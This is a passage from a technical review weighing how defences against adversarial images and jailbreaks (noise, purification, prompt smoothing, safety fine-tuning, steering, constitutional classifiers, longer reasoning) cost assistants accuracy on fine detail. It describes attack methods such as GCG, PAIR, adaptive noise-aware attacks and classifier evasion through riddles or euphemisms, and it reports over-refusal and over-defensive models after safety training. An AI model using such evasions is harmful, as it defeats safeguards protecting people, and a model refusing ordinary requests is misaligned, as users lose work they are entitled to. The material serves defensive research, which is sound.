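Noise is also a poor way to remove the attack. An attacker can change all 338,688 values of a 336-pixel colour image by 8/255 each. For a pattern that large, c√k / 2σ is about 91, so an ideal reader who knew the pattern could detect it through the noise with near certainty. Noise protects an ordinary encoder because the attacker tuned the pattern without it, but an attacker who knows about the defence can include noise when tuning.

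Searching for a dot is harder than checking a known spot. A dot that covers four values with a contrast of 0.2 is four standard deviations above the background noise. With the halfway threshold, a reader who checks 1,000 empty places on a page will see about 23 dots that aren't there. If the reader raises the threshold enough to leave only one false dot, they will miss 18% of the real ones. This makes noise especially harmful to counting, because missed dots and false dots both change the answer.

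Errors also add up when a user needs a long string. If a model has a 98% chance of reading each digit of a ten-digit account number correctly from a noisy copy, it gets the whole number right only 82% of the time.

### How much voting restores

Voting over several noisy copies can recover some of what one copy loses, because each copy has fresh noise. An ideal reader detects the mark with a contrast of 0.05 over four values 69% of the time from one copy. A majority vote is right 89% of the time with nine copies and about 98% with 25. Averaging the pixels of nine copies would do slightly better than voting over them, at 93%. With enough copies, however, the average approaches the original image, including the attack.

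Voting helps only if the assistant is right more often than wrong on each copy. The ideal reader always is, but a real assistant may mistake a faint decimal point for noise. If it reports a real decimal point in 40% of the copies, a majority vote over nine copies reports it only 27% of the time, and adding copies lowers that rate further. SmoothGuard includes the unaltered image among its ten, but gives the answer for that image no more weight than each of the other nine.

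### General questions about photographs

Oh and colleagues applied each defence to 1,000 ordinary photographs from A-OKVQA, a set of questions that need some general knowledge, and asked LLaVA-1.5 the questions. The table shows the scores alongside the attack success rates from their test with unlimited pixel changes.

| Defence | Successful attacks (%) | A-OKVQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 82.0 |
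| Blur, 3 by 3 pixels | 39.0 | 80.1 |
| Heavy compression | 37.7 | 78.1 |
| Diffusion purification | 40.4 | 41.2 |
| UniGuard with optimised text | 25.2 | 81.8 |
| UniGuard with plain instruction | 25.7 | 77.2 |

Blur, compression and purification protect about equally well here, but blur lowers accuracy by 1.9 points, compression by 3.9 and purification by 40.8. With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1 point, so the loss from blur could be close to zero, while the loss from purification is far too large to be due to chance.

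A long purification run could explain such harm. Wang, Zuo and colleagues found that 50 to 150 steps changed a picture's content little, while 500 steps changed it visibly and 750 produced a substantially different picture. Their diffusion model also works only at 256 by 256 pixels, so the defence has to shrink larger images and then enlarge them back, which they warn may add artefacts.

UniGuard's two versions differ only in the text they add to the prompt, so that text must cause the 4.6-point gap between them. The pattern added to the image lowers accuracy very little, unless the optimised text happens to improve the answers. A fixed pattern doesn't have to destroy information the way random noise does, because a model could in principle learn to subtract it.

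Oh and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the pattern may hide important details, and they report that a strength of 64/255 can reduce accuracy on ordinary tasks. They found minimal losses at 16/255 and 32/255 on MM-Vet, a broader test of assistants, but the pattern stops fewer attacks at 32/255 than at 64/255.

Malik and colleagues report that strong noise left LLaVA's performance on ordinary images "largely intact" in both captioning and question answering. They argue that CLIP's pretraining makes it tolerant of moderate noise, which shifts an ordinary image's vector only slightly and leaves its meaning unchanged. The formula supports the same conclusion for captions, since a dog or a bus covers thousands of pixel values, but not for a faint dot.

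### Noise, skill by skill

MM-Vet scores each skill separately, so reading can be compared with recognition under the same noise. Wang, Zuo and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.1 to MM-Vet's images. Each cell gives the score without noise, then with it.

| Skill | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | InternVL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 26.7 → 24.0 | 33.0 → 31.3 | 59.9 → 54.4 |
| Recognition | 34.9 → 29.0 | 37.9 → 36.3 | 53.5 → 47.1 |
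| Reading text | 13.5 → 16.9 | 23.9 → 21.9 | 71.9 → 66.8 |
| Spatial awareness | 19.1 → 20.7 | 28.5 → 25.7 | 69.7 → 61.1 |
| Mathematics | 7.7 → 7.7 | 11.5 → 3.8 | 65.4 → 53.5 |

Whether noise hurts reading more than recognition depends on the model. InternVL2, the best reader of the three, loses 7% of its reading score and 12% of its recognition score. LLaVA loses 8% of its reading score and 4% of its recognition score, while MiniGPT-4 reads slightly better with noise. If most of the text in MM-Vet is large and dark, the formula would predict little unavoidable loss, and the drops in the table would come mainly from the models' lack of training on noisy images.

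The largest drops are in mathematics, where one misread digit can make an answer wrong. However, the scores are consistent with a set of only 26 questions. If the set was that small, LLaVA went from three right answers to one.

A direct test of how these defences affect fine detail would use scanned documents, dense charts and crowded scenes at full resolution. Oh and colleagues measured usefulness on A-OKVQA and MM-Vet, and Wang, Zuo and colleagues used only MM-Vet. Neither benchmark is designed to separately test reading small print, counting or recognising small objects. Studies of damaged images come closer to testing these skills, but they don't test whether the damage would stop an attack.

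### Reading through blur and pixelation

*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) is the most detailed of these studies. It began with a trial of 18 kinds of image damage on six models, using 100 questions that require reading text in an image and reasoning about it. To compare the kinds fairly, the researchers adjusted each one until the damaged images were equally different from the originals on a perceptual metric. The table gives the average share of its accuracy that a model lost across four strengths of damage.

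| Damage | Average relative loss |
|---|---|
| Pixelation | 46% |
| Glass blur (small random shifts, then blur) | 45% |
| Motion blur | 29% |
| Defocus blur | 27% |
| Gaussian noise | 12% |
| Lower contrast | 4% |

For the same visible change, defocus blur harmed reading more than twice as much as noise did, and pixelation almost four times as much. In contrast, blur looked nearly harmless on A-OKVQA, but the blur there was light and the questions seldom depended on text.

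However, two defences that change an image by the same visible amount may not protect equally well. The metric may be so sensitive to noise that a little noise scores the same as a heavy blur. The trial does not measure how much reading ability each defence removes at the strength that stops a given attack, which is what a developer needs to know.

Even a light blur can degrade small print. The blur in UniGuard's comparison replaces each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 square around it. A black line one pixel thick keeps a third of its contrast, and a single black pixel keeps a ninth. Vertical strokes one pixel thick with two-pixel gaps disappear, because every square covers one column of stroke and two of gap. Strokes several pixels thick only soften at the edges, so the same blur does much less harm to a high-resolution scan.

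Pixelation is the closest match for purification. Cheng and colleagues describe versions that shrink an image and enlarge it again, with blocks of 4, 6 or 8 pixels. A diffusion model that works at 256 pixels does much the same, since each new pixel covers a block of about 4 by 4 on a page 1,024 pixels wide, or 8 by 8 on a page 2,048 pixels wide. Cheng and colleagues left pixelation out of their main test because moderate pixelation made characters unrecognisable. Purification at 256 pixels would therefore lose most small print before adding any noise. A diffusion model that works at higher resolution would avoid this particular loss.

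In the main test, 18 systems answered 812 questions about images with five kinds of damage (glass blur, motion blur, stretching, snow and a shift between the colour channels), each at three strengths. One set of questions covers documents, receipts, handwriting and similar text, and the other covers charts, tables and geometry diagrams. "Average kept" is the share of a model's clean accuracy that remains on average, and "worst kept" is the share that remains under the most harmful condition. All figures are percentages.

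| Model | Text: clean | Text: average kept | Text: worst kept | Charts: clean | Charts: average kept | Charts: worst kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7 | 98.6 | 92.0 | 71.5 | 98.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7 | 91.1 | 79.9 | 71.8 | 87.6 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 79.7 | 96.1 | 87.5 | 78.2 | 89.2 | 62.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 57.3 | 94.1 | 83.5 | 56.7 | 89.2 | 63.1 |

Altering images harms chart reading more than ordinary text reading. Across all the systems, accuracy under the worst condition was 83% of clean accuracy on text but only 68% on charts, tables and diagrams. Shifting the colour channels by a few pixels caused much of the loss. A sentence is often readable with a letter missing, but a chart may contain nothing else that shows the height of a blurred bar.

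A model's score on clean images does not predict how well it handles altered ones. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had the best clean score on charts but lost more than a third of it in the worst condition. Gemini 3 Flash lost very little on average, which suggests that a model can read moderately altered images almost as well as clean ones. These models are older than the best assistants of late 2026, whose losses could be smaller.

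Asking models to reason step by step raised their accuracy on clean images but did not reliably protect it when images were altered, since reasoning can't recover a number the model never saw. With step-by-step reasoning, the share of its chart accuracy that Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct kept under the worst condition fell from 63% to 59%.

Two kinds of image damage can do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. In a small trial with GPT-5.1, pixelation and snow together lowered accuracy by 12.7 points, nearly twice that sum. Other pairs lowered accuracy by less than the sum. Purification shrinks an image and adds noise, so testing shrinking and noise separately may underestimate its effect on reading.

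### Fonts, colours and silent mistakes

*Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) compares fine and coarse perception more cleanly because it tested both with the same image damage. Models had to identify properties of printed text, including its font and colour. Gemini 3 Flash identified 66.7% of fonts in clean images, but blur lowered this by 17.3 points and JPEG compression by 10.2. Colour recognition stayed above 90% even under severe damage. Telling fonts apart depends on seeing the ends and edges of strokes, while colour fills the whole letter.

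Blur removed most of the advantage that Gemini, the best model, had in recognising fonts. Qwen3-VL-8B scored between 46% and 53% under every condition. A defence could have the same effect as blur, in which case tests on a weak assistant would underestimate the loss for a strong one. But a blurred letter can lose the features that identify its font and still be legible, and Gemini 3 Flash kept nearly all its reading accuracy in the test by Cheng and colleagues.

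*CLEAR* (2026) includes a benchmark that could extend such comparisons. It applies 16 kinds of image damage at three strengths to six existing tests, which range from coarse perception to fine-grained reasoning. But its published score for each strength averages all 16 kinds, so small losses under other kinds could mask a serious loss under blur.

Whether users notice a loss of accuracy depends partly on the kind of damage. In *Losing the Plot* (2025), models tested on charts often recognised that a blurred image was poor and asked for a better one. They seldom mentioned image quality when the damage came from noise, compression, or changes in brightness or colour, even when people could no longer tell the charts apart. Someone whose assistant adds noise to images or compresses them may therefore upload a clear chart and get a confident wrong number, with no warning that the assistant read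 a degraded copy.

### When an altered image is easier to read

Lightly altering an image sometimes improves fine perception. In *Reading ≠ Seeing*, mild JPEG compression raised GPT-5.2's font score from 53.5% to 61.8%, possibly because it smoothed away distracting texture. MiniGPT-4's reading score also rose under noise, but Wang, Zuo and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model is unstable, which seems more plausible than a real benefit from noise.

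Training a model on noisy images can reduce the harm they do, but the results so far are mixed. Wang, Zuo and colleagues report these MM-Vet scores before and after the fine-tuning on noisy images that DiffPure-VLM relies on:

| Assistant | Original, clean | Original, noisy | Fine-tuned, clean | Fine-tuned, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 26.7 | 24.0 | 26.9 | 27.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 33.0 | 31.3 | 30.3 | 29.8 |
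| InternVL2 | 59.9 | 54.4 | 56.2 | 52.5 |

Only MiniGPT-4 improved after the fine-tuning. The gap between clean and noisy scores also narrowed for LLaVA and InternVL2, but mainly because their clean scores fell. Both did worse than before even on noisy images. The safety examples in the training data may have caused some of this loss, so the result doesn't show what training on noise alone would do. Only 467 of the 4,467 general examples involved charts, tables or mathematics, so the models had little practice at reading noisy images.

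A method for reading deliberately obscured text had better results. In *ArmorOCR*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pictures with text that people can read but models often can't. They made several versions of each picture by resizing, stretching, rotating, flipping or compressing it, and another model chose the most readable one. A "teacher" copy of the model received this version and the correct text, and the "student" learned to match the teacher's predictions from the original picture alone. Further training rewarded the student for finding and reading the text correctly.

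After the model learned from altered images, its accuracy on the study's benchmark rose from 29.8% to 57.1%. On text blended into AI-generated pictures, accuracy rose from 5.7% to 82.9%. Scores on three general reading benchmarks stayed about the same, so the training did not noticeably harm ordinary reading.

The gains on small and faint text were much less consistent. On the same benchmark, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 57.1% on tiny text and from 45.7% to 42.9% on low-contrast text, though each drop is probably a single image. On a second benchmark, scores rose from 26.1 to 33.0 on tiny text and from 3.0 to 6.5 on low-contrast text. Resizing or compressing an image can reveal large hidden shapes, but it cannot add detail missing from the original.

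The other models that Cao and colleagues tested, which had no defence and no special training, read between 46% and 69% of the tiny text and between 29% and 74% of the low-contrast text. The images were difficult by design, but a defence that weakens faint strokes would degrade text that some assistants already read poorly.

### The cost of false alarms

A defence can avoid most of these losses by leaving ordinary images alone. For a system that alters only the images its detector flags,

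average loss = share of ordinary images flagged × average loss on those images

If purification lowers accuracy by 41 points and the detector wrongly flags 2% of ordinary images at random, the average loss is about 0.8 points.

The best evidence of harm comes from *Beyond False Stability*. When its drift check restricted strong noise to suspicious images, CLIP's accuracy on untouched images rose by at least 7 points, so adding noise to every image must have lowered accuracy on those datasets by at least that much. This qualifies the finding that noise leaves LLaVA's captions and answers largely intact, because telling similar classes apart depends on finer detail than most captions do.

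Detectors can make assistants less useful. Wang, Zuo and colleagues say that an earlier detector, CIDER, noticeably reduces helpfulness. Another, JailGuard, makes several altered copies of an image by masking, flipping, blurring or resizing it, and treats the image as an attack if the assistant's replies differ too much. An untouched invoice with small print could fail this check, because the assistant may read the original correctly but misread the blurred copy. The check in *Beyond False Stability* may be less prone to this mistake, since CLIP's vector summarises the whole picture and a lost decimal point should hardly change it.

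The harm from false alarms depends as much on which images they affect as on how many there are. If documents make up a tenth of a user's images and all the false alarms fall on them, an overall false-alarm rate of 2% means the defence alters one document in five. A test on ordinary photographs would then find no false alarms.

Selective defences also do not preserve detail in attacked images. If the detector correctly flags an image and the defence adds noise with σ = 0.1, one noisy copy still allows at most 69% accuracy on a mark with a contrast of 0.05 over four values. An assistant could instead tell the user that the image looks suspicious and ask for another copy, which would avoid a wrong reading but leave the question unanswered.

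## What do safety training, filters and prompt rewriting cost?

Safeguards that don't alter the image can have almost no effect on an assistant's usefulness or reduce it a lot. One filter refuses about one request in 2,000, while one kind of safety training appears to have cut an assistant's score on a general test by 28%. Most of these safeguards aim to stop harmful replies, so they do little when an altered image makes an assistant misread a price, because a wrong price isn't harmful content.

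### Rewriting the prompt

Developers can smooth text much as they smooth images. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes several copies of the user's prompt and changes a share q of the characters in each copy at random. The model answers every copy, a judge program labels each reply harmful or harmless, and the user gets one of the replies from the majority.

This defence works best against GCG, an attack that adds a computed string of nonsense to a harmful request. With two copies and 10% of characters swapped, GCG's success rate on the language model Vicuna fell from 98% to 14%, and with more than six copies it fell below 1%. The defence only halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which another language model writes a persuasive request in ordinary English, because such a request still works with a few typos in it.

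The random changes also damage ordinary requests. At q = 5%, a ten-digit account number stays intact in only about 60% of the copies. With 20 copies at this setting, accuracy on PIQA, a test about everyday physical tasks, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. Guessing scores 50% on PIQA's two-option questions, so Llama 2 lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Running 20 copies also takes 20 times as many model queries.

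Robey and colleagues report a variant that avoids the loss on a test of following instructions. If the vote finds the replies harmless, the model answers the original prompt. As described, this rule lets an attack through when the random changes break it, because the replies are then harmless and the model answers the original prompt with the attack intact. Robey and colleagues nevertheless report similar robustness, so their program may include a step that the description omits.

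In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) rewrite prompts in ways that should preserve their meaning, instead of adding random typos. For example, the model summarises the prompt, translates it, corrects its spelling or changes its verbs to the past tense. A small trained network chooses among seven types of rewrite, favouring summaries for attacks and spelling correction for ordinary requests.

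The table compares this method, SemanticSmooth, with others. The first three columns give the percentage of explicit instructions that each model followed, and the last gives the success rate of PAIR attacks prepared against the undefended model.

| Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | Attacks on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 44.7 | 60.8 | 100 |
| SmoothLLM, scattered changes | 18.7 | 14.3 | 38.3 | 46 |
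| SmoothLLM, changes in one block | 29.2 | 25.8 | 43.3 | 54 |
| Paraphrasing by a second model | 29.8 | 29.2 | 40.7 | 36 |
| SemanticSmooth | 44.2 | 31.1 | 58.7 | 20 |

The losses are much larger here than on PIQA, probably because these instructions depend on exact wording. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a film review in English with no capital letters, and the summary omits the requirement to write in English.

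SemanticSmooth lowers the scores of Vicuna and GPT-3.5 by less than 3 points, but it lowers Llama 2's by 13.6 points, or 30%. Each model rewrites its own prompts, so a model that paraphrases badly gives worse answers. The small losses may be slightly understated, because the network that chooses the rewrites was trained partly on other prompts from the same test. PAIR attacks aimed directly at the defended Vicuna succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 76% without a defence.

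All these tests used text-only models. Rewriting the prompt doesn't change an attacker's pattern in the image, so paraphrasing alone would probably not stop an image like the one Su and colleagues tested, which weakened refusals across many different requests.

### Training an assistant to refuse

Developers can also fine-tune an assistant on examples of requests it should refuse. VLGuard is a collection of safe and unsafe images and requests made for this purpose. Wang, Zuo and colleagues compared it with Robust-VLGuard, the training set used in their DiffPure-VLM defence. The table shows MM-Vet scores and the percentage of toxic replies to provocative prompts, all with ordinary images.

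| Assistant | MM-Vet, original | MM-Vet, VLGuard | MM-Vet, Robust-VLGuard | Toxic, original | Toxic, VLGuard | Toxic, Robust-VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 59.9 | 42.9 | 56.2 | 50.5 | 27.7 | 29.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 33.0 | 28.8 | 30.3 | 57.7 | 50.3 | 43.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 26.7 | 17.5 | 26.9 | 34.8 | 41.3 | 16.0 |

The published table lists InternVL2's change with VLGuard as −7.0, but the listed scores fall from 59.9 to 42.9, a drop of 17.0. Every other change in the table matches its scores, so either the −7.0 or the 42.9 is a misprint. The −7.0 is more likely to be wrong. If the true score were 52.9, noise in the image would lower it by about 10 points, to the listed 42.6, but noise didn't lower the scores of the other two assistants trained on VLGuard at all.

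If InternVL2 lost 17 points, most of that loss was avoidable, because Robust-VLGuard made it almost as safe with a loss of 3.7 points. Even if it lost 7 points, nearly half of the loss was avoidable. MiniGPT-4's loss with VLGuard brought no safety benefit, since its replies became more toxic.

The training examples explain at least part of the difference. Wang, Zuo and colleagues argue that the brief answers in existing datasets make assistants worse. They therefore had GPT-4V write longer ones. They also describe InternVL2 as over-defensive after VLGuard training. The published scores don't show how much of each drop comes from refusals, short answers or misread images. Misreading is possible even with Robust-VLGuard, which retrains the image encoder.

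When Wang, Zuo and colleagues raised the share of safety data in InternVL2's training, toxic replies became rarer and the MM-Vet score fell slightly. Training for more rounds on the same mixture also reduced toxicity, with almost no effect on MM-Vet.

### Why weak steering can look free

Steering changes a model's internal vectors while it runs, without retraining it. A developer compares the vectors for good and bad replies, finds the direction that separates them, and adds a multiple r of that direction at chosen layers. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound on the safety gained and another on the helpfulness that remains.

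Let B be the share of safe replies minus the share of unsafe ones, and B₀ its value without steering. If the added direction cleanly separates safe from unsafe replies in the last layer, then

B ≥ tanh(a·r + artanh(B₀))

where a depends on the model and the behaviour. In terms of odds, each unit of r multiplies the odds of a safe reply by at least e²ᵃ. Near the middle of the range, B rises in a straight line.

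Helpfulness is the probability P of the right answer to an unrelated question, and P₀ is its value without steering. Wolf and colleagues assume that a safety direction has a random effect on the answers to such questions. Leaving out a factor close to 1, they show that with high probability

P ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)·α·(1 + b²r²/2))

where b measures the size of the random effect and α, between 0 and 1, measures how tight the bound is.

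The loss is quadratic because small random effects largely cancel. Suppose two wrong answers are equally likely, and steering multiplies the weight of one by e^(br) and the other by e^(−br). For a small r, one gains almost exactly what the other loses, so their average weight grows by a factor of only about 1 + b²r²/2 and the right answer loses very little probability.

Suppose a model gives safe replies to 25% of harmful requests and right answers to 80% of ordinary questions. Let a = 1 and b = 0.5, which are within the ranges Wolf and colleagues fitted to their experiments, and treat both bounds as exact, with α = 1.

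| Steering strength r | Safe replies | Right answers | Loss in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 80.0% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 35.5% | 79.9% | 0.1 points |
| 0.5 | 47.5% | 79.5% | 0.5 points |
| 1 | 71.1% | 78.0% | 2.0 points |
| 2 | 94.8% | 72.7% | 7.3 points |
| 4 | 99.9% | 57.1% | 22.9 points |

At a steering strength of 0.5, safe replies nearly double and right answers fall by half a point. A test with 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a developer using one would probably miss the loss and could honestly report that steering didn't reduce accuracy. Doubling the strength makes the loss four times as large. Raising it from 2 to 4 improves safety by only 5 points and lowers accuracy by almost 16.

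The theorem only sets an upper limit on how helpful the steered model can be, and that limit is loose because α was at most 0.5 in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. With α = 0.5 in the example, the limit starts at 89%, above the model's true accuracy, and drops below 80% only when r passes 2.8. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that weak steering makes a model less helpful. The evidence for a quadratic loss at small strengths comes from the experiments. In Llama 2 13B, performance on exam questions and programming tasks peaked near r = 0 and fell along a curve on both sides. At r = 2.5, the model's behaviour had changed from mostly unsafe to mostly safe, while its performance on the exam questions had dropped only modestly.

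These tests used only text, and the quadratic form depends on the steering direction being random with respect to ordinary questions. If the direction also interfered with ordinary answers, moving away from it could improve both safety and helpfulness.

### Removing a direction that does harm

Assistants that read images may have such a direction. In *Two Birds, One Projection*, Han, Seol and colleagues (2026) compared an assistant's vector for a text prompt alone with its vector for the same prompt plus a blank image. The blank image contains no information, but it shifts the vector in a similar way for harmful and ordinary prompts. When the researchers enlarged this shift, the assistant complied with more harmful requests and did worse on ordinary questions, sometimes answering "No" to everything.

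Their method, TBOP, removes the shift. It collects the shifts from many prompts, finds the 32 directions that account for most of their variation, and puts them in the columns of a matrix V. It then replaces the vector h at the end of the prompt with

h′ = h − V·Vᵀ·h

which deletes the part of h that lies along those directions. Unlike steering, this requires no choice of strength. It also needs no second run of the model, whereas ETA, a defence that checks and rewrites replies, takes about 60 times as long.

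Han and colleagues tested TBOP on LLaVA-1.6. The first two columns give the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded in two safety tests. ScienceQA is a multiple-choice science test.

| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion parameters | MM-SafetyBench | HADES | MM-Vet | ScienceQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 38.9 | 39.1 | 41.9 | 57.2 | 1,715 |
| ETA | 8.3 | 3.5 | 40.1 | 56.5 | 1,699 |
| Immune (steers word choice) | 9.4 | 14.5 | 21.2 | 41.3 | 1,395 |
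| TBOP | 5.1 | 5.5 | 44.0 | 63.1 | 1,870 |

TBOP improves every score, so safety and usefulness can improve together when the same fault harms both. Immune, however, halves the MM-Vet score.

The gains in usefulness may not reflect better perception. MME uses yes-or-no questions and ScienceQA is multiple choice, so the score often depends on a single word. Removing a bias towards "No" would raise the MME score even if the assistant's perception had not improved. MM-Vet requires open-ended answers, but it has only 218 questions, so a gain of 2 points could be chance.

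Han and colleagues also computed the directions partly from held-out sections of MM-SafetyBench and MME. With prompts from MME alone, the success rate on MM-SafetyBench fell only from 38.6% to 36.5%, whereas with prompts from MM-SafetyBench alone it fell to 7.1%. If harmful and ordinary prompts shared the same faulty directions, either set should have worked. The method did generalise to HADES, which supplied none of the prompts. The main comparison omits harmless requests that look dangerous, so some of the extra safety could come from over-refusal. It also omits pixel changes computed against the defended assistant.

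### Filters around the model

A classifier can check requests and replies without changing the assistant. If the classifier flags nothing, the assistant sees and answers as it would without one. The drawbacks are over-refusal and extra computation.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained such filters on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution. One classifier reads the request and another reads the reply as the model writes it. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a version focused on dangerous chemistry led to about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

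*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to the first design. Attackers had evaded that design by asking the model to write in riddles or to call chemicals "food flavorings", so the replies looked harmless to a classifier that checked only the reply. The new "exchange" classifier evaluates each reply together with the request.

Reading both with a large classifier is expensive, so the final system works in two stages. The first stage is a probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the assistant while it writes. The assistant has already produced those numbers, so the probe costs almost nothing. A separate language model checks only the exchanges that the probe finds suspicious, about 5.5% of traffic. The saving follows from simple arithmetic:

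cost per request = first stage + share passed on × second stage

An earlier two-stage version first ran all traffic through a small language model, which used a third as much compute as the second stage, and passed on 10% of it. If the second stage would use 1 unit of compute to handle all traffic, this version uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The version with the probe uses about 0.055 units, nearly eight times less, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

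They compared four systems. A serious breach is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| System | Computation (last generation = 100) | Requests refused | Serious breaches per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two language models in stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
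| Probe, then language model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The new filter costs 3.5% as much to run as the previous one. If the previous filter added roughly 24% to the cost of running the assistant, as the original filter did, the new one adds less than 1%.

The paper compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the original's 0.38%. But the paper's own version of the last-generation design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new architecture. The gain in robustness is also less certain than it looks in the table. Testers found one serious breach in 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the last generation's breach rate, they would have expected 3.7 breaches, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

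The refusals are unlikely to fall evenly on users. These filters cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did. If 1% of requests concerned chemistry or biology, and all the refusals (0.05% of requests) fell on them, the filter would block one in 20 of those requests. Some of the refusals are presumably correct, so at most 0.05% of all requests are wrongly refused.

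Evading a filter can also leave the attacker with a less capable model. Two attacks that split up the request and disguised the reply lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other.

### More time to reason

Longer reasoning is unusual among defences because it tends to improve ordinary answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this defence in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* by letting OpenAI's o1 models reason for longer before answering, without training them on any of the attacks. Longer reasoning uses more computation and delays the answer.

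The success rate of many attacks fell towards zero as models reasoned more on text tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic with misleading instructions inserted. Human testers needed 11 attempts on average to get o1-preview to break its rules at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest. More reasoning helped little when an attacker could rephrase a request for dangerous information to sound innocent, because the rules did not clearly forbid an answer. Attackers could also weaken the defence by getting a model to reason less.

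The image tests used photographs from Attack-Bard, which other researchers had altered by up to 16/255 to fool Google's Bard. A version of o1 that reads images had to name the object in each photograph. More reasoning raised its accuracy on both the altered photographs and the untouched originals, so part of the gain was probably better recognition in general. The attack was also weak, because nobody had computed the alterations against o1. Even so, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack succeeded 46% of the time, and that this fell only to 39% with the most reasoning shown.

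McDonald and colleagues argue that reasoning helps only if the model can still interpret the attacked image. They fine-tuned the encoder of a reasoning version of InternVL3.5 with the method behind FARE and repeated the test. Extra reasoning then improved accuracy on attacked images much more than it had with the original encoder. For example, when shown a photograph of a weevil, the model with the original encoder reasoned that the insect's characteristic snout was absent and answered incorrectly. With the robust encoder, it mentioned the snout 28 times and answered correctly.

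They found the same pattern under a stronger attack computed for each model. The attacker tried to make three versions of LLaVA repeat an insult written in the image, and the researchers told the models to ignore any text there. This instruction made the attack much harder against the version built on ΔCLIP, made little difference with FARE, and failed to protect the version with ordinary CLIP. A developer who wants reasoning to protect against altered images may therefore need a robust encoder first, and has to accept any loss in reading ability that comes with it.

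The robust encoder also changes how a successful attack alters the image. In another test, the attacker tried to make the assistant call a football a cube. Faint noise was enough to fool ordinary LLaVA, but the attack on the ΔCLIP version succeeded only by making the ball itself look like a cube.

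## Can utility benchmarks hide a real loss, and what test would show it?

Utility benchmarks, which test ordinary usefulness, can hide a real loss. Developers use them to support claims that a defence does little harm to capability. But if few of the questions depend on fine detail, a defence can badly damage an assistant's ability to read small print and barely change its score. Many benchmarks are also too small to rule out a loss of one percentage point, which takes several thousand questions. Some popular ones have about two hundred.

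### Losses that an average dilutes

When a benchmark averages many tasks, a large loss on one of them barely changes the score. A 9-point loss on just one of 16 datasets would lower the average by less than 0.6 points. In Nie and colleagues' figures, R-Adapt+ loses an average of 2.8 points over 16 datasets, but 9.3 on dishes and 9.2 on satellite images. Those two datasets account for about two fifths of the total loss.

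Separate scores for each skill can also be too broad. *MM-Vet* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports six skills, but it includes counting in recognition, along with naming objects, scenes and colours. If a tenth of the recognition questions involved counting, and a defence halved the counting score from 40 to 20, the recognition score would fall by only 2 points.

The choice of benchmark can reverse the result. Han and colleagues tested MLLM-Protector, which adds a detector for harmful replies, on the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6. The MM-Vet score rose from 45.6 to 47.1, while the MME score fell from 1,773 to 556. A developer who published only the MM-Vet score could report that the defence improved the assistant. An assistant that couldn't see the images could still answer about half of MME's yes-or-no questions correctly by guessing, so a drop this large probably comes from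 refused or rewritten replies rather than lost perception.

### Questions that are too easy

If an assistant gets everything right without a defence, adding one can make its perception much worse before the score drops. Nie and colleagues tested R-Adapt+ in LLaVA on 300 photographs, with three questions about each. The attack had a budget of 16/255 and tried to change what the assistant reported about one object. They counted a reply as correct if it identified the original object. The table gives the percentage of correct replies for different budgets used to train the defence.

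| Training budget | Captions, clean | Questions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100.0 | 100.0 | 21.3 | 22.6 |
| 4/255 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 38.7 | 36.3 |
| 8/255 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 64.3 | 61.9 |
| 16/255 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 85.3 | 79.4 |

The strongest setting appears to offer a great deal of protection while lowering clean accuracy by less than 2 points, but this result supports a claim only about recognising main objects, not finer details. LLaVA-1.5 gets only about three quarters of VQAv2's questions about photographs right, so a score of 100% on this test mainly shows that its questions are easy. An object that fills a quarter of a photograph stays recognisable after a blur that would erase a line of print.

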